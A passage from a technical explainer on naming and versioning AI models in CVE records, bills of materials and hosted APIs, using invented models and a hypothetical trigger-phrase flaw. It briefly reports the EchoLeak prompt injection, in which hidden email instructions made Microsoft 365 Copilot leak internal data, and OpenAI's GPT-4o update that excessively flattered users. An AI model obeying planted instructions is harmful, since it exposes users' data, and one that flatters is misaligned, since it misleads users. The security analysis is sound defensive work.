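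Mirrors cause the opposite problem, giving one set of files several purls. A hospital might copy Quillow-8B to an internal server and add that server's address to the purl as a qualifier. A volunteer might upload the same files to another Hugging Face account, which changes the namespace. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) searched public code for 16,977 flagged models by exact identifier, which misses copies under other names.

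The clinic in the worked example may have only a file that pell sent by email. The `generic` type is for packages that fit no other type, and it can carry a file's digest in a `checksum` qualifier. The Package URL project recommends a more specific type where possible, and two people using `generic` could easily choose different names for the same file.

### The packageURL field in CVE records

On 29 October 2025, the CVE Program released version 5.2.0 of its record format, which added an optional, dedicated field for purls, `packageURL`, to the affected entry. CNAs must still provide the names that every affected entry requires.

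The purl can't include a version. The release notes, CVE Program's *CVE Record Format version 5.2.0*, explain that it could conflict with the versions listed elsewhere in the entry. An entry for the invented base model might therefore look like this:

```json
{
  "vendor": "Quillow Labs",
  "product": "Quillow-8B",
  "packageURL": "pkg:huggingface/quillow-labs/Quillow-8B",
  "versions": [
    {
      "version": "4b7e19c2d05fa8361e9b7c40d2f8a65b13ce907a",
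      "status": "affected"
    }
  ],
  "defaultStatus": "unknown"
}
```

A scanner would take the purl from a user's inventory and separate the commit hash from the rest. It would compare the rest with `packageURL`, then look for the hash in the list of versions. If it found the hash, it would return "affected".

Suppose Quillow Labs then corrects a typo on the model's description page, which is a file in the same repository. The correction creates a new commit, so anyone who downloads the model afterwards gets the same flawed weights under a different commit hash. The scanner doesn't find that hash in the list and returns "unknown".

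The CNA could set the default status to "affected", but this would also cover any later commit that fixed the flaw, until the CNA listed that commit as an exception. It could instead use the `git` version type to give a range of commits. Hashes don't show the order of commits, so the scanner would need the repository's history, which might be gone if the repository was deleted.

The record format's own rules can confirm that the field contains a valid web-style identifier, but not that it contains a well-formed purl. Brinker's proposal therefore left most of that check to CVE Services, the system through which CNAs submit records. *Introduce a Validation Library* (Brinker, 2025) later proposed an official validation program that CNAs could run on their own computers before submitting. It was still a proposal in June 2026.

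### How CPE names and purls coexist

The CVE Program intends to keep both CPE names and package URLs (purls). Its *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025) describe CPE as best for commercial software and purls as best for open source. Brinker considered replacing CPE entirely but rejected the idea because major vendors such as Microsoft, Adobe and Oracle don't distribute their products through package managers. Creating more CPE names also seemed unrealistic, since NIST had struggled to keep up for over a decade and wanted to stop supplying them for CVE records.

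A company makes an open model like the invented Quillow-8B, as with commercial software, but people download it from a shared site, as with an open-source library. The purl seems the better choice to me, because the name exists on the day of release and nobody has to ask NIST for it.

The main drawback of having two schemes is that one product gets several names. If a CNA writes only a purl and a customer's inventory has only a CPE name, the scanner misses the flaw. Brinker acknowledges this risk and says that the CVE Program will have to monitor it. Names can be translated between the schemes, but *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (2026) reports that the translation is often ambiguous or incomplete. For example, GCVE's *Hugging Face Transformers* entry links a single CPE product for Transformers, a library for running models, to two purls,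 one for the PyPI package and one for the source code on GitHub.

A scanner can't rely on a field that CNAs rarely fill in. To check adoption, Brinker suggested looking after six months at whether about 5% of new records had a purl within three months of their creation. At the October 2025 workshop, Jerry Gamblin of Cisco reported that over 85% of CNAs supplied full severity scores and weakness types, but that software identifiers lagged behind.

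As of early December 2026, no well-known CVE record seems to have a Hugging Face or MLflow purl, although a few lesser-known ones may. Even flaws that involve a particular model tend to be listed under the software that loads it. NVD's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) concerns the way Transformers loads LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. The affected products include Red Hat's OpenShift AI and its individual container images for training models. Listing the software makes sense because the fault is in the loading code, but it means the new purl field hasn't yet been tested much on models themselves.

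### Digests of weight files

A digest identifies a model file by its contents, whatever the model is called. SHA-256, the most common method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. The same bytes always give the same digest, and any change gives one that looks unrelated. The digest of the word "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" with 185f8db3. Finding two different files with the same digest is so hard that a match means, for practical purposes, that the files are identical.

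The digest of the invented Quillow-8B, if its weights were in a single file, might be:

`sha256:7c1e90b45ad2f6380be47c19d3a6582f91c04e7b26fd8a53e8b71d064f9a2c35`

This string stays the same if Quillow Labs changes its name, if the repository disappears, or if the hospital calls its copy `model-final-2`. Editing the description page doesn't change it either, because that page is a separate file. So if a CNA published the digests of flawed weight files, a scanner could recognise an exact copy anywhere.

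A digest matches only an exact copy of a file, and people rarely keep weights exactly as they found them. Converting a model from PyTorch's format to Safetensors may keep every number the same, but the new file has a different header and layout, and so a different digest. Splitting a 16 GB file into four parts produces four new digests. Storing the same numbers in a different numeric format also changes the digest. For example, the number 1 is stored as hexadecimal 3C00 in the standard 16-bit format, but as 3F80 in bfloat16, another 16-bit format that is popular in machine learning.

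Quantization goes further because it changes the numbers too. For example, a simple 4-bit method might divide the weights 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.04 by a scale of 0.1 and round the results to 7, −3, 1 and 0. It stores those integers along with the scale. When a program loads the model, it multiplies them by the scale and gets 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 and 0.00. The original values are lost, so nobody can reconstruct the parent's file and check its digest. A second volunteer who chose a different scale would get different integers, and therefore a different digest, from the same parent.

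In the invented family, the weight files of Quillow-8B, Quillow-8B-Support and pell's 4-bit version have three digests with no visible relationship. The clinic could use the digest to confirm that its file is exactly the one pell published, but not to discover that Tarnside or Quillow Labs was involved.

A CNA can't use digests to describe a range, because their numerical order has nothing to do with which file is older. The CNA would have to list the digest of every flawed file, including each format and each way of splitting the weights. If Quillow-8B had 300 derivatives, the list could contain well over a thousand digests, and it would be out of date as soon as someone made another derivative.

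It might help to compute a digest from the model's weights, in a fixed order and format, instead of from the file. This digest would stay the same if the file's header changed or the file were split into parts. Fine-tuning and quantization would still change it, because they change the weights.

Version 5.2.0 of the CVE record format has no dedicated field for a digest. Brinker's proposal originally included OmniBOR identifiers, which are computed from a file's contents. The CVE Program's development history shows that Brinker moved them to a separate proposal after feedback from the CVE Board. Version 5.2.0 also stopped accepting undefined fields in the affected entry, so a CNA can't add its own field there. It could still put a digest in the version field, but scanners would have to be set up to look for it there.

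### Containers and signed manifests

Some developers distribute models in container images, which bundle a program with the files it needs. Each image has a manifest, a short file that lists the digest of each layer of content. The manifest's own digest identifies the whole image. If a company updates the operating system files in an image that contains Quillow-8B, the image gets a new digest even though the layer with the weights hasn't changed.

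Container images also have tags such as `latest`, which their owners can move to a new image, much like a branch name. The purl type for these images, `oci`, therefore uses the digest as its version, with the tag as extra information. Mismatches can still occur because the examples in the Package URL list write `sha256%3A`, with the colon encoded, whereas ECMA-427 forbids encoding colons. A scanner has to decode both forms before it compares them. In a CVE record, the digest would have to go into the list of versions, because the purl can't include a version.

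A digest by itself doesn't show who published a file. An attacker who replaces the weights on a download page may also be able to replace the digest printed next to them. Digital signatures deal with this. In the Model Signing project of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, the publisher signs a manifest that lists the digest of every file in the model. A user then checks the signature, recomputes the digests and compares them with the manifest, and the check fails if any file has changed.

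*TAIBOM* (2025) proposes separately signing and versioning the weights, the configuration, the training code and the code that runs the model. This would suit a company like the fictional Tarnside, which might change a configuration file every week and its weights once a year. After each configuration change, customers could check that the weights were still the ones Tarnside had signed.

A signature, like a digest, doesn't link a derived model to its parent. When pell quantizes the fine-tune, Tarnside's signature isn't valid for the new file. If pell signs the new file, the clinic can be sure that it came from pell. But the signature doesn't show which model pell quantized unless pell also signs a statement that names the parent.

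| Identifier | What it names | Who issues it | Is it ordered? | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPE name | A product, usually with a version | NIST, through its dictionary, though others can propose or create names | Only if the maker numbers its releases in sequence | No dictionary entry, or two spellings of a vendor or product |
| Hugging Face purl | A repository, or one commit in it | Anyone, from the repository's name and commit hash | Only with the repository's history | Renaming, mirrors, a branch name or a missing version |
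| MLflow purl | A numbered model on one server | Whoever runs the server | Yes, within one model name on that server | A move to another server |
| SHA-256 digest | The exact bytes of a file or container manifest | Anyone who has the file | No | Conversion, splitting, fine-tuning or quantization |
| Signed manifest | A set of exact files and the signer | The publisher | No | A change to any file in the set |

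## Hosted models that change behind a fixed name

A customer of a hosted model has only an endpoint (the web address that receives requests) and a model name to put in each request. The provider runs everything else, so the customer has no file to hash and no repository to point to.

Suppose the invented company Tarnside starts offering its fine-tune as a hosted model under the alias `tarnside-support`. In March, a researcher finds that the hidden phrase works on it. In April, Tarnside replaces the weights and the phrase stops working. In May, it replaces them once more and the phrase works again. A customer who looks up the record in June and sees "tarnside-support, affected" can't tell which of those months the record refers to.

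### What a provider can change

At least six parts of a hosted model can change while its name stays the same.

| What changes | Invented example at Tarnside | Does the model's name reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Tarnside trains the model on newer conversations | Yes for a snapshot, no for an alias |
| System prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's text | Tarnside adds an order to ignore instructions in attachments | No |
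| Filters, separate programs that check requests and answers | Tarnside blocks emails that contain the hidden phrase | Rarely |
| Precision | Tarnside stores the weights at 8 bits each instead of 16 | Usually not |
| Serving software | An update to Wickload changes how it picks the next word | No |
| Routing | Tarnside sends long emails to a different group of servers | No |

Any of these can introduce or fix a flaw. Tarnside could block the hidden phrase with a filter without changing the weights, and a later routing mistake could send some emails to servers that lack the filter.

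A model's name sometimes shows whether it has filters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes two models with the same specifications and price, but only Fable 5 has safety classifiers, which are filters that can decline a request. A record could therefore list one model and leave out the other. The name still doesn't show when Anthropic last changed the classifiers. OpenAI's *Models* describes the alias Daybreak Blue as general-purpose models with safeguards for defensive cybersecurity work, so OpenAI could change either the models or the safeguards without changing the alias.

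### Aliases, snapshots and retirement at three providers

Anthropic makes the most detailed promise. Under its *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID refers to one fixed snapshot, and the company doesn't update that snapshot's weights or configuration. An improved version gets a new ID. But the promise doesn't cover the serving infrastructure, which includes the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic that picks each word. Anthropic warns that updates to this infrastructure can cause small differences in behaviour, and are the most likely explanation if a stable model starts to act differently.

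Anthropic's names are also easy to misread. `claude-opus-4-6` is a snapshot, while `claude-opus-4-5` is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic dropped the dates from its snapshot names with the 4.6 generation, so an inventory tool has to check the generation to determine whether a name is a snapshot or an alias. In 2025, Anthropic typically moved its aliases to a new snapshot within a week of its release.

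OpenAI also uses both kinds of name. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, snapshots let customers lock in a version to keep its performance and behaviour consistent, but the only snapshot listed there is `gpt-6-astra`, with no date. OpenAI's *Shared*, a reference list of model names, has both `gpt-5.5` and `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23` for an earlier model, but only undated names for the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models. A customer can't tell from an undated name alone whether OpenAI might later point it at new weights.

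OpenAI's *Changelog* records updates to the model behind the alias `chat-latest` on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. Each entry recommends other models for production use, but none describes how the model's behaviour changed.

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that affected GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, without changing either model's name. Image encoding turns a picture into numbers for the model, and the bug had made both models worse at understanding images. They had been available for three days. OpenAI advised customers to rerun their evaluations.

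Google promises less for its fixed names. As of July 2026, it said a stable model "usually" doesn't change. Names that end in `latest` switch to each new release of that kind of model, and Google emails customers two weeks before the switch. For example, Google switched `gemini-flash-latest` to its new Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026, according to a copy of Google's changelog on Tech Dev Notes (2026).

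A provider can also return an identifier with each answer. In 2023, OpenAI introduced `system_fingerprint`, which identifies the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration (OpenAI, 2023). That covers nearly everything in the table above. A customer who saved it could later see that something had changed, but not what. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* now marks the field as deprecated, and its sample answer, from GPT-6.2 Astra, doesn't include it.

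Google's responses have a `modelVersion` field, according to its *GenerateContentResponse*, which should help a customer who uses an alias find out which model answered. The version isn't always available. According to the *FirebaseAILogic Framework Reference*, Google's software for Apple devices fills in "unknown-model-version" if the server doesn't send a version. Google also doesn't describe the field as covering filters or serving software.

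| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names that can move | Aliases such as `chat-latest` | Undated names of models before the 4.6 generation | Names ending in `latest` |
| Promise for a fixed name | Consistent performance and behaviour | Same weights and configuration, though serving infrastructure may change | Stable models "usually" don't change |
| Notice of retirement | 6 months for most models, 3 for specialised variants, possibly 2 weeks for previews | At least 60 days for publicly released models | At least 2 weeks for previews |
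| Identifier returned with an answer | `system_fingerprint`, now deprecated | No build identifier in its guide to model IDs | `modelVersion` |

Old records are harder to use once a model has been retired. Requests to a retired Anthropic model fail, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and requests to a retired Google model typically fail too, according to Google's *model versions*. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026. If someone reported a flaw in it now, an outside researcher could not test the report through Anthropic's own service.

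Amazon Bedrock and one of the Google Cloud services that offer Claude set their own retirement dates, so a model listed as retired in Anthropic's table may still be running there, and its users may still be exposed.

OpenAI's machine-readable list of available models has an optional `shutdown_date` field, which an inventory tool could check every night. A field with the date of the model's last change would be more useful for matching vulnerability records.

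### The "exclusively-hosted-service" tag

Under rule 5.1.11.1 of the CVE Program's rules for CNAs, a CNA MUST apply the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" to a CVE record when every known product in the record exists only as a fully hosted service. The CNA MUST NOT use the tag if the flaw also affects a product that customers run on their own machines.

The tag applies to the whole record, so the CNA can't use it for either model if the record lists both the invented hosted model `tarnside-support` and the downloadable Quillow-8B. Tarnside's hosted customers would then have to work out for themselves that they have nothing to install.

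A provider that fixes its own service may not publish a record. Rule 4.2.2.2 recommends disclosure and a CVE ID if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone other than the CNA or supplier has to act or assess the risk. If a provider believes it fixed a minor flaw before anyone exploited it, neither condition clearly applies.

### CVE-2025-32711 and two other Copilot records

Microsoft published a record for CVE-2025-32711, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Labs, who called the flaw EchoLeak, showed that an attacker could get Copilot to leak internal data by sending someone an email with hidden instructions. The victim didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, and NVD scored it 7.5.

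GCVE (2025) reproduces the whole record. Its affected entry is short:

```json
{
  "vendor": "Microsoft",
  "product": "Microsoft 365 Copilot",
  "versions": [{ "version": "-", "status": "affected" }]
}
```

Microsoft's record gives the version as a hyphen. Software that followed the CVE Program's matching procedure would return "affected" only if the customer's inventory also listed the version as a hyphen. For any other version it would return "unknown", because Microsoft set no default status. The record has the hosted-service tag, so a person can still see why there is no version number.

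The record does not include the dates when the flaw in Copilot began and was fixed, even though the CNA rules allow dates in a record. Its dates include 9 April 2025, when Microsoft reserved the ID, and 11 June, when it published the record. Microsoft may have known of the flaw by April, although CNAs also reserve IDs in batches.

The CPE names don't help either. Microsoft's name allows any version from "-" upwards, so it still covers Copilot today. NVD's name has a hyphen in the version field, which means "not applicable". NVD added this name on 10 July 2025, about a month after publication, according to ICS-CSIRT's *CVE 2025 32711* (2025).

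In a second record, shown by Intruder, the flaw is entirely different. An attacker could use a link that redirects the victim to an untrusted site and gain extra privileges. The record has the same hosted-service tag, and NVD gave it exactly the same CPE name:

`cpe:2.3:a:microsoft:365_copilot:-:*:*:*:*:*:*:*`

A company that puts this name in its inventory will get alerts for both flaws and keep getting them long after Microsoft has fixed the service. If the administrator stops the alerts by telling the scanner to ignore the product, the next Copilot flaw will go unnoticed.

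The third record, CVE-2025-53787, is for an information leak in Copilot's Business Chat. STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat* (2025) gives the remediation level as "Official Fix", which comes from the severity score and confirms that a fix exists. It doesn't give the date the fix reached customers.

Microsoft writes much more specific entries for software that people install. Its record for CVE-2025-49756, reproduced by GCVE (2025), lists the product (Microsoft 365 Apps for Enterprise), the platforms, and an upper version limit. An administrator can compare that limit with the version on a laptop.

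In its advisory on EchoLeak, Microsoft told customers that it had already dealt with the flaw and that they didn't need to do anything. A security team might still want to know whether an attacker had read the company's emails in May. To search the right logs, the team needs to know when the flaw began and ended. The record doesn't help establish those dates. Some commentary on it is misleading, such as the advice from Appsecure, a security company, to apply Microsoft's patches immediately, when customers of a hosted service have no patch to apply.

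### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the company changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

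In under a week, a ChatGPT user could have used the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a different system prompt, and then the old weights again, all under the name GPT-4o. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

Too much flattery probably isn't a vulnerability under CVE's definition, but a security flaw could come and go in the same way. An affected entry could have listed "ChatGPT with GPT-4o" and the period from 25 to 29 April. It couldn't have given a version number that users would recognise, because ChatGPT didn't show them one. The period would also have been slightly too long for some users, who got the older version back earlier on the last day than others did.

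### Claude in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes another kind of change. Three faults in the company's serving systems overlapped that summer and made some of Claude's answers worse.

| Fault | What went wrong | Models and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Some requests went to servers configured for much longer inputs | Claude Sonnet 4, from 5 August. Anthropic began to deploy a fix on 4 September |
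| Corrupted output | A wrong setting sometimes made unlikely words likely, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer | Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September |
| Compiler bug | The software sometimes dropped the most probable next word | Claude Haiku 3.5, 25 August to 4 September; possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests |

Customers who had followed the usual advice and chosen a dated snapshot, such as `claude-sonnet-4-20250514`, were not protected from any of this, because the weights had not changed.

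The CNA could have described the corrupted output fairly easily in an affected entry by listing Claude Opus 4.1 on Anthropic's own API from 25 to 28 August. It would have had to include the platform, because the same model on Amazon's and Google's platforms didn't have this fault. A customer could then have checked the code or text that Claude produced on those four days.

Misrouting is much harder to record. It affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. A CVE record has no status for "affected some of the time", so the CNA could only have marked the whole period as affected. A customer who sent a million requests at the lower rate would expect about 8,000 to have gone to the wrong servers, but couldn't tell which ones from the version name. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later requests in the same conversation were likely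 to go there too.

Anthropic took weeks to find the causes, partly because its evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting. A provider can't publish accurate dates for a change it hasn't noticed, so customers have some reason to run their own tests.

### Testing an endpoint from outside

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its programming answers that they could run directly fell from 52% to 10%. A customer who used the alias `gpt-4` would have moved from one version to the other without changing any code.

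In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Narayanan and Kapoor disputed many readers' conclusion that these results proved GPT-4 had become less capable, arguing that behaviour and capability are different. The first version of the prime number test had used only primes. The older model nearly always answered "prime" and the newer one nearly always answered "not prime", so the apparent drop in accuracy from 97.6% to 2.4% came from a change in the model's usual answer. The newer model also often put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running as pasted, but the original researchers hadn't checked whether the code inside was correct.

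The objection is right about capability, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the model has changed. A program that pasted GPT-4's code straight into a file did break. Later researchers mostly set quality aside and ask whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model. This is hard to tell because language models choose words partly at random, so even an unchanged model rarely gives the same long answer twice.

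A test works like this:

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts and fixed settings.
2. Send each prompt several times and save the answers. Call these set A.
3. Later, or at another provider that claims to run the same model, do the same again. Call these set B.
4. Measure how far apart the two sets are. One common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a similarity score for any two answers, for example the number of positions at which they have the same character. Then MMD² = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B). If both sets have the same distribution of answers, the result should be near zero.
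5. Find out whether the distance could be due to chance. For each prompt, mix the answers from both sets, deal them out at random into two new sets, and compute the distance again. Repeat this thousands of times. This is a permutation test.
6. Count how often the shuffled distance is at least as large as the real one. If this happens in fewer than, say, 5% of shuffles, conclude that the model has changed.

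Suppose a customer of the invented `tarnside-support` asks it ten times on Monday whether a certain refund is allowed and gets eight "yes" answers and two "no" answers. On Thursday, the same prompt gets three "yes" and seven "no". Let the similarity of two answers be 1 if they are the same and 0 otherwise. Counting each answer's match with itself, the average similarity is 0.68 within Monday's set and 0.58 within Thursday's. The average between the two sets is 0.38, so MMD² is 0.68 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.50.

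A random shuffle of these 20 answers gives a distance at least as large about 7% of the time, so with one prompt the customer can't rule out chance at the 5% level, even though the change looks big. If a second prompt showed the same shift and the customer added the two distances together, a random shuffle would give a total at least as large only about 1.5% of the time.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin used this approach in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). As a reference, they ran the weights Meta had released for four of its Llama models, and compared the answers with those from commercial providers of the same models. They first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, for instance by quantizing or fine-tuning them. With an average of ten samples per prompt, a test that compared text position by position had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical alteration about three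 times in four.

In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 endpoints, and 11 (35%) gave answers with a different distribution from Meta's weights. A customer who chose a provider by the model's name had a fair chance of getting a model that behaved differently. A bug or a different numeric format could have the same effect, so the result doesn't show that these providers were dishonest.

This test is possible for open models because their reference weights are available. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic has reference weights for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so customers can only compare a closed model's current answers with answers they saved before the change.

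Repeating such a test every day for many endpoints is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2025) describes a method that cost about a thousandth as much as earlier ones. It uses the log probabilities that some providers return, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. The test requests a single word of output and compares the average log probabilities at two times. It detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning.

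Providers are withdrawing the log probabilities this method needs. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra doesn't return them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a successor that needs only the model's text output. It looks for prompts on which two first words are almost equally likely, since a tiny change to the model can then change which word is more likely. The method matched the sensitivity of tests that use log probabilities and cost about one-thirtieth as much as existing text-only tests.

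But such prompts reveal most when the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are, is close to zero. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature, and Anthropic removed the setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026. Customers can still sample answers at the default temperature, but they will probably need more of them. The method also worked best on models that don't reason at length before they answer, and most leading models do.

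Besides costing money, frequent testing produces false alarms. Someone who tests an unchanged endpoint every day at the 5% significance level should expect about 18 a year. A stricter threshold reduces that number but needs more samples to catch the same change. A test can also miss a fault that affects few requests. When Anthropic's misrouting began, a test with 25 prompts and ten samples of each would have received only about two of its 250 answers from the wrong servers.

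A detected change isn't evidence of a vulnerability either. If none of the test prompts contain the invented hidden phrase, Tarnside could introduce or remove the flaw without affecting the results. A customer who knows the phrase would do better to send it to the endpoint directly. The general tests are more useful for showing that an old result no longer applies, for instance that a security team's clean report from January was about a different model.

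### Date ranges and snapshots

The simplest remedy is to give dates. A CNA could give a version range a type that sorts by date. An entry for the first period in which the invented hosted model was vulnerable might be:

```json
{
  "vendor": "Tarnside",
  "product": "tarnside-support",
  "versions": [
    {
      "version": "2026-03-02",
      "lessThan": "2026-04-14",
      "versionType": "date",
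      "status": "affected"
    }
  ],
  "defaultStatus": "unknown"
}
```

The version type `date` is made up for this example, so scanners would need added support for it. They would also have to compare it with the dates of a company's requests, whereas an inventory normally shows what the company runs today. If Tarnside's customer had used the service on 20 March, the scanner would report "affected", even if the service had since become safe. That result would help someone decide whether to search old logs or warn patients.

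Dates work well if a change reaches everyone at once. For a gradual rollout like the one that ended the GPT-4o episode, the provider would have to give times and accept that they were approximate. Dates alone also can't separate affected requests from unaffected ones in a case like Anthropic's misrouting.

Another remedy is to require providers to offer fixed snapshots. A CNA could then list the snapshot's name, and customers would know which weights they were using. This would have helped with GPT-4o if ChatGPT's users had been able to choose a snapshot, but not with the three Claude faults.

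Snapshots also have a security drawback. If Tarnside fixes the hidden-phrase flaw with new weights, everyone on the alias gets the fix automatically, but customers on the old snapshot keep the flaw until they switch. Providers also can't run every snapshot forever. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that researchers lose access to the retired models.

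### Change logs and build identifiers

A public change log takes the provider little effort to keep. OpenAI's entry on the image bug is useful because it names both models, describes the problem and gives the date of the fix. Both models had come out on 22 September, so a customer can work out that the bug lasted three days at most. If every change had an entry like that, a CNA could copy the dates into a record. The entries for `chat-latest` are less useful because they give only the date.

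Providers have reasons for not writing more. OpenAI said it had been silent about the GPT-4o update because it expected the change to be subtle. In its notes on an earlier GPT-4o update, in August 2024, it described measuring and communicating fine differences in behaviour as an open research problem. The difficulty is real, because nobody can list everything a retrained model will do differently in the way a developer can list changed lines of code.

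Providers may have other reasons for not publishing every change. A description of a new filter could help attackers get round it, and competitors could use details of precision or routing to work out how a provider keeps its costs down. A large provider also changes its servers so often that a complete log would be too long for most customers to read.

A build identifier avoids most of these objections because it can be meaningless to outsiders. The provider would compute a short value from the weights, system prompt, filters and serving configuration, and return it with every answer for customers to save. If a flaw were later found, the provider would publish the values for the affected builds, without having to disclose what the filter did, and customers could search their logs for them.

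This is also the only one of the four remedies that could have identified individual requests in the misrouting case, if the two groups of servers had different values. As with file digests, the CNA would need to list each value, perhaps with dates for customers who hadn't saved the values. The list could be long if a provider updates its servers several times a day, but software can search it easily.

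OpenAI's `system_fingerprint` field was close to this design. It gave customers something more specific than a name to save, although it was never tied to vulnerability records and customers had to trust that OpenAI changed it whenever the system changed. Build identifiers combined with date ranges seem the most useful of the remedies here, so OpenAI took a step backwards for anyone who needs to match a record to a hosted model when it deprecated the field.

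## Describing a model and its parents in CycloneDX and SPDX 3.0

A build identifier or a digest can identify the exact model a company ran, but not the models it was derived from. Somebody has to record those separately, usually in a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what a product contains. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both can describe an AI model and list its parents.

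### What an ML-BOM adds

An ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM) lists packages, their versions and their dependencies, the other packages they need to run. For Tarnside Desk, the invented help-desk program, the SBOM would list the framework Wickload and perhaps a 16 GB file. It would have no standard place to record that the file is a language model, that Tarnside trained it on customers' conversations, or that the training started from Quillow-8B.

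A machine-learning bill of materials (ML-BOM), also called an AIBOM, adds these facts. CycloneDX and SPDX 3.0 both allow models and ordinary packages to be listed and linked in one file, so the ML-BOM doesn't have to be a separate document. The Institute for Security and Technology's policy memo *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) proposes that policymakers encourage AI vendors to use such inventories to disclose the models, datasets, software and services in their products.

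Often only a model's maker can fill in an ML-BOM reliably. According to Red Hat Research's *AI BOM for Compliance and Security*, developers can record many properties, including lineage, reliably only while training or building the model, and the information may be gone once the model is in use. The clinic in the worked example can't produce a proper ML-BOM by examining pell's 4-bit file, so it needs one from pell.

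### Tarnside's fine-tune in CycloneDX 1.7

This is part of an invented inventory for Tarnside Desk 4.1. The text after each double slash is an explanatory comment, which JSON doesn't allow.

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "metadata": {
    "component": {                        // the product itself
      "bom-ref": "desk",
      "type": "application",
      "name": "Tarnside Desk",
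      "version": "4.1"
    }
  },
  "components": [
    {
      "bom-ref": "support-model",         // a label used only in this file
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "Quillow-8B-Support",
      "version": "3",
      "purl": "pkg:mlflow/quillow-8b-support@3?repository_url=https:%2F%2Fmlflow.tarnside.example",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "e35b08d1..." }],  // shortened
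      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [{                   // the parent
          "type": "machine-learning-model",
          "name": "Quillow-8B",
          "purl": "pkg:huggingface/quillow-labs/Quillow-8B@4b7e19c2d05fa8361e9b7c40d2f8a65b13ce907a",
          "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "7c1e90b4..." }]
        }]
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "datasets": [{ "ref": "support-chats" }]
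        }
      },
      "properties": [{
        "name": "cdx:ai-ml:model:parameter:tune_method",
        "value": "full,sft"
      }]
    },
    { "bom-ref": "support-chats", "type": "data",
      "name": "Tarnside support conversations" },
    { "bom-ref": "wickload", "type": "framework",
      "name": "Wickload", "version": "1.9" }
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    { "ref": "desk", "dependsOn": ["support-model", "wickload"] }
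  ]
}
```

Every component has a type, which restricts its other fields. According to the documentation of SBoM, a software library for CycloneDX files, a model card should accompany every component of type `machine-learning-model` and must not accompany any other type. If an inventory tool lists the clinic's model as a `file`, that entry cannot validly include a model card.

The model card contains the model's parameters, test results and known limitations. Its `datasets` field points to a separate component for the training data, so several models can refer to the same dataset.

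CycloneDX lists a model's parent in `ancestors`, under `pedigree`, which holds a component's history. Each entry in `ancestors` is itself a component, so it can have a purl, a digest and its own pedigree, but all three are optional. In CycloneDX's published example, a text-to-speech model has the parent `base-phoneme-model`, version 0.9.0, with links to the parent's model card and to a record of how its maker built it. The parent has no purl or digest, so a program that matches purls cannot identify it, although a person can follow the links.

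The `ancestors` list can also be ambiguous. Suppose pell's inventory for the 4-bit file lists both Quillow-8B-Support and Quillow-8B as ancestors. That could mean that one is the parent and the other the grandparent, or that pell merged the two. If pell instead puts Quillow-8B inside the pedigree of Quillow-8B-Support, Quillow-8B can only be the grandparent.

CycloneDX has no built-in field for how someone made a derivative, but the project maintains standard names for extra properties. In its *cdx:ai-ml Namespace Taxonomy*, `tune_method` takes keywords such as `full` (the training changed all the weights), `sft` (it used labelled examples) and `lora` (a common way to make an adapter). Tarnside changed every weight and used labelled conversations, so `full` and `sft` both apply. A similar property, `quantization`, gives the precision of the weights, and pell could set it to `q4_k_m`, a common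 4-bit scheme. The taxonomy has no keyword for a merge, but writers may use similar values of their own.

The taxonomy defines `tune_method` in its table but uses `tuning_method` in its example, so a program that searches for only one will miss inventories that use the other. The example also puts the property inside the model card, while the Tarnside fragment puts it in the general property list that every component can have, so a careful program would check both places.

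### A parent is not a dependency

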